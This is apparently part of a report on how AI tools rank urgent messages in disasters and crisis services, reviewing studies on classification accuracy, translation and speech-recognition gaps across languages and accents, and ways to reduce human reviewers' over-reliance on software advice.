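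In a later competition, CrisisFACTS, systems had to write daily summaries that answered responders' questions. According to *DQNC2S* (2024), the 2022 material for Hurricane Florence alone included 180,286 texts over 15 days. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports that a system using the language model Llama covered 16% of the important facts in the 2023 edition, about twice that year's average of 7.8%. Language models have improved greatly since then.

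In November 2026, Molek, Venable and colleagues published newer results in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*. They used HumAID, a dataset in which people had sorted 77,484 tweets from 19 disasters into ten categories, and gave seven models the same instructions the human labellers had received. All seven models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a field team could use them without an internet connection.

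The best model overall, Qwen3, had an F1 score of 0.894 for reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 for requests and urgent needs. Another model, Gemma2, found 82% of the requests, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were requests. It would have flagged roughly 15,000 tweets to find about 1,350 of the 1,651 requests. A reviewer spending 30 seconds on each flagged tweet would need about 125 hours to read them all.

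The category for injured and dead people also includes people who are trapped, so the high score doesn't show that a model can tell someone who needs a boat from someone who has died. Molek and colleagues suggest splitting the category, because injuries and deaths differ in urgency and need different teams. The category for requests is also broad, covering appeals for money and clothing as well as evacuation.

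A service with an internet connection could use a much larger model and would probably get better results. Molek and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance varied with model size, and a 2026 study in which further training on HumAID improved one of the small models. The service would still need to measure performance on rescue requests separately, because gains on common categories can raise a model's average score while it still misses these rare requests.

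A model can score respectably on a category and still miss obvious signs of it. Low and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, an older small model, on 13 kinds of problem in crisis conversations. It averaged 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave it phrases that clinicians considered unmistakable signs of each problem. It recognised 91% of them on average, but only half for the problem it handled worst.

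### How far do people agree?

If two people disagree about which messages are urgent, a model can't match them both. TREC Incident Streams gives no estimate of the highest score a model could reach, because the organisers could not afford a second assessor for each tweet. The assessors' standard for urgency may also have changed over time. They called about 1% of tweets critical in earlier years, but more than 10% in the first round of 2021. Buntain and colleagues think a change in how they collected the tweets may explain the increase, but they can't rule out a change in the assessors' thresholds.

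The Israeli hotline did check agreement. Three psychologists reread 600 chats, of which volunteers had labelled 200 as not suicidal, 200 as general suicide risk and 200 as imminent risk. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between the volunteers' and psychologists' labels was 0.731. The volunteers' labels were evenly divided among three categories, so chance agreement was one-third, and the two groups must have agreed on about 82% of the chats. A model that copied the psychologists perfectly would therefore appear wrong on about 18% of them if researchers scored it against the volunteers' labels.

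Levi-Belz and colleagues' own model fell well short of this. It found 49.2% of the chats with imminent risk, and 46.7% of the chats it flagged did involve imminent risk. The model counted phrases from a list, so a modern language model might do better. But the task is hard for any reader because everyone in the comparison was suicidal.

### What the messages leave out

Molek and colleagues also tested whether models could pick out messages with enough detail for responders to act on. They used six questions based on ETHANE, a format that British emergency services use to report incidents. For a request, the questions cover the location, the type of incident, hazards, access, what the person needs and how many people need it. A message gets one point for each of these facts it states.

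People agree more easily on whether a message states a location than on how urgent it is. The researchers used GPT-4o to score all the tweets, and its answers matched one researcher's on 356 of 360 questions.

Most of the requests contained little information. Of the 1,651 requests, 410 stated none of the six facts and another 637 stated only one. Just 18 stated four, and none stated more. Many were probably general appeals rather than calls for rescue, but a frightened person struggling to type may also leave out nearly all of these facts.

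The researchers propose that a coordinator could set a minimum score to reduce the number of messages to read. With the model Gemma3 and a minimum of four, 97 requests remained, including 16 of the 18 most complete ones. This would cut the reading by 94%, but it would also remove the message about the grandmother, which has no address and gives no details of hazards or access. The score measures how easily a responder could act on a message, which has little to do with how badly its author needs help. A better response to a low score would be to ask the person where they are.

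### How Crisis Text Line orders its queue

Crisis Text Line has ranked its texters by suicide risk for years. When it started in 2013, counsellors read the whole queue and decided by instinct whom to help first, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*. Its first automatic method was a list of 50 words, including "die", "cut" and "suicide", that moved anyone who used one to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that the list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

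The charity replaced the list with a model trained on conversations that counsellors had later classed as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate. It raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list, but its miss rate was only 13% lower. If the list had missed 30 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the model would have missed about 26.

A later version used neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and that the service was "positioned" to answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. In one case, a texter who had overdosed on lithium went straight to the top of a record queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds. These are the charity's own figures from several years ago. They don't show how many lower-risk texters the model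 also moved to the top, where they could delay help for someone in greater danger.

The model read only a texter's opening messages, so it had little information if someone began with "hi, can I talk to someone?" But a low score does less harm here than after a flood, because a counsellor still reaches everyone who stays in the queue. According to Experience Magazine, the charity aimed to send a personal reply within 30 seconds to high-risk texters and within five minutes to everyone. The counsellor can then ask about plans and means, and doesn't have to rely on the software's ranking.

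Without ranking, a person in immediate danger can wait behind many who are not. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* notes that in 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. The study's model, CMD-1, detected high-risk messages with a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, and the response time fell from more than ten hours to ten minutes, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. Even at that accuracy, if 2% of messages were high-risk, about 60% of the flags would be false alarms. Dismissing them would add little work if each took a minute. One of the researchers said the clinical teams who use the model, rather than its developers, should choose its threshold.

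### Jokes, rumours and false requests

A model may misclassify sarcasm, labelling the wine joke as a plea for help or "lovely, the river's in my kitchen" as a joke when the kitchen is under water. Context often makes the meaning clear, but a system that scores each message separately can't take into account a photograph of the kitchen that the same person posted a minute earlier.

Some false requests are discovered only after somebody replies. According to *FAIIR* (2024), Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service for young people, has labels for pranks and for people testing the system. Staff apply these labels as part of their record of each conversation, after a prank has already taken up a counsellor's time.

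Coordinated false requests could do more harm. Suppose someone posts 200 invented pleas from one side of a city to draw boats away from the other. A duplicate filter would catch identical copies, but a language model can easily write 200 different versions. A stricter filter might then remove real pleas from neighbours on the same flooded street, because they describe the same water at the same time.

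Checking whether other sources confirm a message helps with rumours. *MTLTS* (2021) reports that adding a tweet verifier to a summarising system raised the share of verified content by about 12%. But a family alone in an attic may have no witnesses to confirm its message. Buntain and colleagues point out that a fact with few supporting messages may be important because it is rare, or may be false.

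Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, compare messages with outside evidence instead. They gave a language model more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes, each with official estimates of the earthquake's impact, and the model rated each tweet's plausibility from 1 to 5. This could help identify a false report of collapsed towers where the ground barely shook. It would be less useful against invented pleas from the worst-hit area, because they would match the estimates, and it could make a real collapse outside that area look false. The researchers recognise that local damage can differ from the estimates, so they don't treat a mismatch as proof that a tweet is wrong.

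### Confidence scores and reworded prompts

Douglas and colleagues also had the model give a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each rating. These scores help a reviewer only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the messages it rates urgent with 80% confidence should be urgent. The researchers mainly asked whether the scores vary between messages and whether they change the resulting reports. Before relying on the scores, a service would also have to compare them with what turned out to be true.

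A model that was well calibrated in one disaster may be badly calibrated in the next, because the share of urgent messages changes. If urgent and non-urgent messages otherwise look the same as before, then

new odds = old odds × (odds of an urgent message now / odds of an urgent message before).

Suppose 10% of messages were urgent in the earlier disaster and 1% are urgent now. If the model scores a message at 50%, its odds of being urgent were 1 to 1 at the old rate. At the new rate they are 1 × (1/99) / (1/9), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. The correction multiplies every message's odds by the same factor, so the order of the list doesn't change. But if the service sends an alert whenever an uncorrected score reaches 50%, 11 of every 12 messages that just reach the threshold will be false alarms.

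The words that signal urgency also differ from one disaster to the next. A model trained on the Colorado floods might learn to treat "Boulder" as a sign of urgency, which would be no use in Houston. Buntain and colleagues found that systems did worse when assessors labelled more of each event's tweets, including those the systems were less sure about. They suspect that many of the added tweets were peculiar to one event, so systems trained on many different disasters had seen few like them.

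Small changes to a prompt can also change a language model's answer, as Low and colleagues note. "How urgent is this message?" and "Does this person need rescue?" may produce different rankings of the same messages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that translating a scenario can move a model's rating from "not urgent" to "critical". A service could ask the model several versions of the question and have a person review the message when the answers differ.

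In Low's study, about 3% of the language models' outputs were unusable because they were not in the required format, and the researchers replaced them with random scores. That is acceptable in an experiment, but an emergency service would need to send any message without a usable score to a person, because a default score of zero would put it at the bottom of the queue.

### When the reviewer sees only a summary

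A summary can hide all of these problems. Suppose the software condenses 300 messages into "Residents of the Mill Lane area report flooding and power cuts. Several households are staying upstairs." Both sentences are true, but the coordinator can't tell from them that four of the residents have no upstairs, that the model was unsure about half the messages, or that one report of a power cut came from another town.

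Good writing makes such a summary easier to accept but is not evidence of accuracy. *CrisisLTLSum* (2022) asked people to rate crisis summaries separately for coherence and accuracy, each from 1 to 5, so a summary could score 5 for coherence and 1 for accuracy. Summaries lost accuracy marks mainly for statements that were wrong, mixed up or absent from the source, so one that left out the four people at Mill Lane could still have scored 5 for accuracy.

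Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to notice than false statements. She can check a suspicious sentence against the original messages, but a fluent paragraph gives no sign of which message it left out. Software that favours facts with many supporting messages will tend to report the power cut that 200 people mentioned and drop the collapsed stairs that only one household could see.

Douglas and colleagues propose separate reports for claims with different levels of plausibility and confidence, so that unusual claims stay visible for someone to verify. This would help if the software had interpreted the message from Mill Lane correctly but rated it low on plausibility or confidence. If it had classified the message as building damage with high confidence, the coordinator would have to open the original to learn that anyone was trapped.

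## What happens when messages come in many languages, dialects and accents?

Software is more likely to misread a request for help in Yoruba or Jamaican Patois than one in standard English. Written translation into English covers far more languages than it did a few years ago, but large gaps remain in emotion recognition and speech. Human reviewers often can't correct the resulting errors, because a reviewer who doesn't know the language must rely on a translation, which may contain the same mistake as the ranking.

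### Where a message can go wrong

The problem is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, though many have millions of speakers. In *AfriSenti*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, which native speakers labelled as positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment is a poor guide to urgency, but the difficulties they describe could just as easily affect a request for rescue.

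The software first has to identify the language. At the time of the study, Twitter's tool recognised only one of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, Amharic. The researchers' searches for Amharic words also returned tweets in Tigrinya, which uses the same script. A system that confuses the two languages will send the message to the wrong translator.

People also mix languages within a sentence. One tweet in the Hausa collection reads "Aunt rahma i luv u wallah irin totally dinnan", which combines Hausa with English and an Arabic oath. Software that assigns one language to each message may miss the most important words.

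Spelling also causes problems. Some phone keyboards lack letters that Twi needs, so people type "c" for "ɔ". Hausa distinguishes *Bàaba* (dad) from *Baabà* (mum) by tone, but people usually type "Baba" for both on social media, so a rescuer might not know whether to look for a man or a woman. In Igbo, almost the same words can mean "sometimes you act with great maturity" or be a question about whether someone will ever talk sense. Intonation distinguishes the two in speech, but a tweet may not show it.

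Software that takes idioms literally misinterprets them. Young Twi speakers say "gyae gyimii", literally "stop fooling", to mean "stop". In an emergency, software could read a phrase for grief that mentions the heart as a cardiac symptom, or a phrase for severe pain as a joke. Translation can also garble place names. A Spanish message from Las Cruces, New Mexico, might become "I'm at the crosses", which no mapping program could locate.

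Even if the translation is good, the model then has to judge urgency, and it has learned to follow instructions mainly from English examples.

### One gas leak in six languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos show how much the last two steps can matter. They used ChatGPT to generate 100 disaster scenarios in English, machine-translated them into 29 languages and had the language model Llama 3.2 rate their urgency. One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area and an immediate need for evacuation and repair teams.

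| Language of the scenario | Model's label |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not urgent |

The wrong labels have different causes. In the Chinese version, the words for "major gas leak" read more naturally as "atmosphere leak", so the translation had already obscured the danger. The Marathi version is a sound translation and includes a word for "urgently", but the model rated it low. A reviewer who saw the Marathi message in accurate English could easily correct the label, but one who saw "atmosphere leak" might not know what to correct.

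Llama 3.2 is a small, older model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. In 16 of the 30 languages, Llama 3.2 also failed to give a usable label for more than 20% of the scenarios, because it refused to answer, made something up or chose a label that wasn't on the list.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos say that human readers, by contrast, judged urgency consistently across languages. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from eight graduate students, and different students read the English and translated versions of each scenario. The paper's breakdown also seems to show that more than a quarter of the scenarios rated critical in English were rated "not urgent" in translation.

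### Scores by language

Later work moved from sentiment to emotion. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) presents texts in 28 languages labelled for emotions such as fear, anger and joy, and tests general language models given only eight labelled examples. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on much the same data, in which teams could train their systems on thousands of examples in each language. The table gives the best result in each test. Accuracy scores can't be compared with F1 scores.

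| Language | Sentiment accuracy, AfriSenti | Emotion F1, general models in BRIGHTER | Emotion F1, best SemEval team |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | – | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Hindi | – | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Hausa | 81% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 71% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Igbo | 80% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Yoruba | 74% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 63% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Emakhuwa | – | 0.20 | 0.33 |

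Training data in the right language nearly doubled the best score for Kinyarwanda and halved the gap between Hausa and English. But Yoruba stayed about as far behind English as before, and Swahili fell further behind. Swahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, so having many speakers doesn't guarantee good results.

Differences between the texts explain some of these gaps. Annotators wrote the Hindi sentences for the dataset, and nearly 80% of those in the test set had a single label, which makes them easier to classify. The Yoruba texts came from news. Still, a vendor that advertised an average score across all these languages would hide that its system barely worked in some of them.

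In *BRIGHTER*, models generally did better with instructions in English, even when the text was in another language. A service can therefore instruct the model in English without translating the message.

### Translate first, or read the original?

A service that translates everything into English can use one model and one set of tests. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with leaving messages as people wrote them. It used 3,153 real WhatsApp messages from an Indian maternal health charity, in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. Annotators had labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency or too vague to tell.

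People had typed 82% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in the Latin alphabet instead of the language's own script. The table shows two models' average F1 scores, weighted by the number of messages in each category.

| Message | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Own script, as written | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Own script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Latin alphabet, as written | 75.9 | 70.5 |
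| Latin alphabet, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Latin alphabet, converted to own script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Translation gave slightly worse results for messages written in their language's own script, but better results for those written in the Latin alphabet. Converting the Latin-alphabet messages to their language's own script worked even better than translating them, perhaps because it changes the spelling but keeps the original words.

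However, a model's average score can rise while it misses more emergencies. In another test, GPT-4o had to convert every message to its language's own script and then reason step by step. For messages in the Latin alphabet, its average score rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When the researchers used this procedure only for messages the model had first called too vague, it caught 69.3%. They tested the conversion and the reasoning together, so either could have caused the drop.

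The four best models missed about a third of emergencies however people wrote. On average, they caught 68.1% of emergencies in English, 66.8% in other languages written in their own script, and 65.4% in those languages written in the Latin alphabet. The study's best-known figure, a gap of up to 24 points between the two ways of writing, found in Nepali, therefore gives too bleak a picture of missed emergencies. With the Latin alphabet, models more often called an emergency too vague (19.4% compared with 11.9%) and less often dismissed it as harmless (15.3% compared with 21.2%). Staff can still identify many of the emergencies called too vague if they quickly ask the senders for details.

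The reasons for the errors also differed by language. Khullar and colleagues had one model explain its labels and another judge whether the first had understood the message. Misunderstanding accounted for 27% of the errors on Hindi messages in the Latin alphabet, 53% for Punjabi, 61% for Marathi, 66% for Nepali, 74% for Telugu and 81% for Kannada. Better triage instructions might therefore fix many of the Hindi errors but would do little for Kannada.

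### How good is machine translation now?

In 2020, researchers and translators compiled TICO-19, a set of pandemic-related sentences in 37 languages. At the time, more than half of those languages had no commercial translation system, but now all but one do. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translators and several language models on this set in May and June 2026. Their chrF++ scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a human translation. A translation counts as usable if it scores at least 45 and passes a second measure. The table shows the best system for each language and direction.

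| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 75 | 75 |
| Nepali | 74 | 56 |
| Bengali | 72 | 51 |
| Swahili | 68 | 62 |
| Persian | 68 | 56 |
| Amharic | 61 | 36 |

Translation into English was usually much better than translation out of it. A coordinator may therefore understand a message in Amharic but be unable to ask its sender a clear follow-up question, such as where they are.

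The test also included languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, most of them low-resource. Only about half had a fully usable translation into English, and no system came close for Dinka. Dedicated translation systems generally did better than language models for these languages, but the researchers mostly tested cheaper or older language models, and stronger ones may do better. Most of the sentences came from encyclopaedia articles and medical papers. Only 104 of the 2,100 or so were conversational, so the scores probably overstate how well the systems would translate messages typed by frightened people.

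Progress was uneven too. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. A service that tested the translator only in 2023 would have missed the drop. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of its models' translations. If this happened to a message about a bleeding child, the coordinator would see nothing unless the system showed her the original.

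### Speech is a separate problem

In a phone call, errors can start before any translation, when software turns the caller's speech into text. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites an evaluation of five commercial speech recognition systems in which the average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. For Jamaican Patois, one large model had an error rate of 89%. Researchers reduced this to 30% by training a smaller model on Patois recordings, but rates for standard English are typically below 5%. A transcript with 30% errors may be little help to a reviewer, since *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites a finding that correcting such a transcript takes as long as typing it from scratch.

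Newer systems have not reliably closed the gap. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. They were consistently good at mainstream US English, but the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation to the next. An emergency service could therefore install an upgrade that seems better to its managers but makes the software useless for some callers.

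Age and disability also matter, though the evidence is less clear. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study with error rates of 15% to 34% for cognitively healthy older adults and 23% to 34% for a group with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, so the ranges overlap considerably. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate of any age group in one dataset. It attributed this to a poorly balanced sample, since there is no obvious reason why their speech should be harder to recognise.

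Distress does not always make speech harder to transcribe. *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) notes that error rates can exceed 35% for some emotions, even in laboratory recordings. But *Fusing ASR Outputs in Joint Training for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) found the lowest error rate for angry speech and the highest for happy speech. Emotions with fewer short utterances tended to have lower error rates, probably because longer utterances give the software more context. Transcription may therefore be less accurate when a caller says only "he's blue".

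Speech recognition can lose very short answers. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If a call taker asks whether a man is breathing and his wife answers "uh-uh", the call taker hears a no. But her answer may be missing from the transcript, and then neither the software that ranks the call from it nor a reviewer who reads only the text will have it.

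A tool for detecting fear in the voice wouldn't solve this. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), which used recordings from a French emergency call centre, 78% of the callers' speech segments chosen for the study were neutral. Galbraith and colleagues cite work in which emotion recognition was 63% accurate on laboratory recordings but 45.6% on real emergency calls.

One proposed system uses failed transcription as a warning. Speaking standard English takes effort for many people in the Caribbean, so a frightened caller may slip into Creole, which the software transcribes badly. If the transcript has a low confidence score and the voice sounds stressed, the system would move the call up the queue for a person to hear. A separate score based on the caller's words would help prevent the system from overlooking people who report a disaster calmly. The design is sensible because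 it sends the calls the software handles worst to a human sooner, but the researchers have not yet tested it on real Caribbean emergency calls.

*In Seattle, 911 Uses "AI" to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) argues that a service can't know whether call-processing software works until it has tested the software on every variety of speech its callers use, including the speech of people with second-language accents or disabilities. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but its argument holds for any city.

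### Live translation of calls

Some call centres now translate conversations as they happen. In August 2026, NMRECC (2026), an emergency communications centre in Massachusetts, announced its first successful use of a new translation service on a police business line. The dispatcher types in English and the caller hears the message spoken in their own language. The dispatcher then receives the caller's reply as translated audio and text.

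Monica Sanchez, a dispatch supervisor in Presidio County, Texas, speaks Spanish but often has trouble with the local dialect, which differs from the one she grew up with in New Mexico. According to GovTech's *911 System Translates Spanish Audio to English in Real Time*, she often had to bring in a third party, which took time. The county's new system translates the caller's speech and gives her a transcript of both sides of the call.

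There is little published evidence that live AI translation of emergency calls works. StateScoop's *How AI-powered live audio translation helps one Texas 911 system respond faster* reports that one dispatcher finds it very accurate. Her opinion is useful evidence if she understands Spanish, but a dispatcher who knows only English could be just as satisfied with a fluent mistranslation. Live calls do have one advantage over written messages, because the dispatcher can ask again if an answer makes no sense, and the caller may notice if a translated question is odd.

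### From Haiti to Türkiye

After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, people could text 4636 for help for free. Many wrote in Kreyòl (Haitian Creole), which most foreign rescuers couldn't read. Kreyòl-speaking volunteers in Haiti and abroad translated the messages, sorted them by need and worked out where the senders were. Someone who had grown up in Port-au-Prince might recognise a church or the local name for a street that wasn't on the rescuers' maps. Robert Munro, who coordinated the translation, later gave most of the credit to Haitians and the diaspora, and very little to new technology.

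Machine translation for Kreyòl became available during the response. William Lewis, one of Bansal's co-authors, described in 2010 how to build such a system from scratch in less than five days. His account showed how quickly engineers could add a neglected language, but a new system lacked information about the neighbourhoods of Port-au-Prince.

Models did more of this work after the earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023. Trapped people and their relatives posted addresses on social media, sometimes as screenshots. Volunteer programmers used software to extract the text from the images, identify addresses and needs, and map them. They could adapt existing Turkish language models, whereas nothing similar had existed for Kreyòl in 2010. But many people in the affected region speak Kurdish or Arabic, and a model trained on Turkish would perform poorly on their messages.

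The volunteers in Haiti could read the original messages, so they could correct both the translation and the priority. If a service keeps the translation and the ranking but replaces those volunteers with a reviewer who knows only English, nobody can make those corrections from the original messages.

### The reviewer who can't read the original

Suppose a man texts in his own language that his mother "has gone quiet", an idiom that means she has stopped responding. The software translates it as "my mother is calm now" and ranks the message low. The reviewer reads the translation carefully and agrees with the low ranking. More time would not have helped her, because the translation removed the evidence she needed.

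It can help if the software ranks the original message and the reviewer reads a translation. Let *t* be the share of urgent messages whose translation loses the urgency. Of the other urgent messages, let *m* be the share that software reading the translation misses and *r* the share that the reviewer misses. Let *o* be the share of all urgent messages that software reading the original misses. If the reviewer reads every message and the errors are otherwise independent, then

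share missed by both, ranking the translation = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *m* × *r*

share missed by both, ranking the original = *o* × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *r*].

Suppose *t* is 10%, *m* is 20%, *r* is 10% and *o* is 30%. The software alone misses 28 of every 100 urgent messages if it ranks translations and 30 if it ranks originals, so translating first looks slightly better. But the software and the reviewer together miss about 12 if the software ranks translations, and only about six if it ranks originals. The benefit of ranking originals would be smaller in practice, because the ranking model will often handle a rare dialect badly if the translator does. And if the reviewer opens only messages near the top, she will never see many of the urgent messages the software missed.

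A bilingual reviewer can recognise the idiom, spot a place name and write back in the sender's language. But knowing a language doesn't mean knowing all its dialects, as Sanchez found in Texas, and few services can have a speaker of every local language on duty at night. Bilingual people also disagree with each other. Annotators who independently labelled 200 of the Indian health messages agreed on 87.5% of them. *AfriSenti* reports a kappa of only 0.20 for the Oromo tweets and attributes it to serious problems with labelling quality.

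Back-translation can check a translation without bilingual staff. The software translates the English version back into the original language and compares it with what the sender wrote. A large difference can expose a translation that dropped a sentence or turned a town's name into a common noun. The check won't catch an error that disappears when the English is translated back. If the software chose the wrong meaning of the ambiguous Igbo sentence, translating that meaning back could produce almost the same Igbo words, and the message would pass. The check can also raise false alarms with Amharic, where a good English translation could come back garbled because translation out of English is so much weaker.

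Showing the original message next to the translation takes little effort. Even a reviewer who can't read the original may notice that a long message has become four words, or that a phone number has disappeared. She can also forward it to someone who speaks the language. For a call, she needs the recording as well as the transcript. But she won't be able to tell from the word "Baba" on the screen whether the trapped person is a father or a mother.

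### People who send nothing

Some of the people in greatest danger send no message. They may be unconscious, too young to write or unable to read, or their phone may be under rubble. Others don't know the number or fear that contacting the authorities will get them deported. Galbraith and colleagues report that Hurricane Maria knocked out 95% of Puerto Rico's cell towers, which left many people there unable to send a message.

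A text model can only rank text. These people aren't in the queue, so a reviewer has no low ranking to correct. Neither a better translator nor an audit of unflagged messages would find them.

A place that sends no messages can look safe. Suppose a valley of 4,000 people normally sends 50 messages an hour on social media. After a storm it sends none, while a nearby town with working phones sends 900, mostly about blocked roads. A coordinator who works down the prioritised list will send every boat to the town. To notice the valley, she needs to compare the number of messages with what she would expect, using a population map and a list of failed phone towers. Even then, she will know only that something may be wrong, and somebody will have to go and look.

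## Which changes to the review process reduce error, and what do they cost in time?

In experiments, people made fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong if they had to think before seeing it, or if a signal indicated how far to trust it. The gains were modest, and few participants were emergency staff. Most remedies also take reviewers' time, which is scarce in a busy service.

### Judging the case first

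A reviewer who records her own priority before seeing the software's has to look at the evidence, and the service learns what she would have decided alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

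When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three slower designs together. People who saw the wrong suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the slower designs and 49% for people with no AI. The slower designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by showing wrong suggestions immediately. Over all the meals, people did about equally well with either approach (56% and 57%). The three slower designs did not differ significantly. A 30-second wait may be acceptable for a patient at a triage desk, but it would add more than three hours over 400 flood messages.

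People who first judge a case correctly on their own sometimes change their answer after seeing an AI's wrong assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read testimony about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right. After they saw it and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, 31% of one group and 30% of the other were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong.

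In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment, but another 67 settled on "medium". A dispatcher who has correctly judged a call urgent might similarly lower it to a middle priority. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI, which is possible only if the service keeps the person's first judgement.

Later studies provide little evidence about wrong advice. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solved brain teasers better if they had to try alone before getting AI help, but the AI gave only helpful answers. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. Their counts were more accurate when they used AI to check finished work than when they had it from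 the start. Checking afterwards took longer, though, and most preferred to have the AI from the start.

Some emergency nurses already choose a triage level before software checks it. At UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, a program called KATE alerts the nurse when it calculates a different level from hers. Because she has to set a level anyway, the alerts take extra time only when the two disagree. According to the Worcester Business Journal, KATE can also reveal mistakes such as swapping a patient's heart rate and breathing rate, which would give the patient a heart rate of 18. The newspaper reports that the hospital's triage accuracy has risen from 55%, but the hospital also updated its triage scale, so KATE may not account for all of the improvement. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that five more emergency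 departments have since adopted KATE.

In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when software acted as a second reader. This shows how much good software can add to experienced doctors' work, but it doesn't show that they would have done worse if they had seen its answer first.

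### Showing doubt or withholding advice

Warning reviewers that a particular recommendation may be wrong lets them focus their time where it is needed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also learned how accurate the model was on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

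A dispatcher could take in a traffic light in a second or two. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, and errors would be much rarer in live work than in the trial. The light would also stay green if all the models misread a message the same way, as they might with a rare dialect.

A system can instead withhold doubtful advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI estimated the probability of each of three causes. For some clinicians, it replaced its wrong estimates with a message deferring to the clinician. The table shows decisions about the causes that the AI would mostly have got wrong.

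| | No AI | AI advice shown | AI advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

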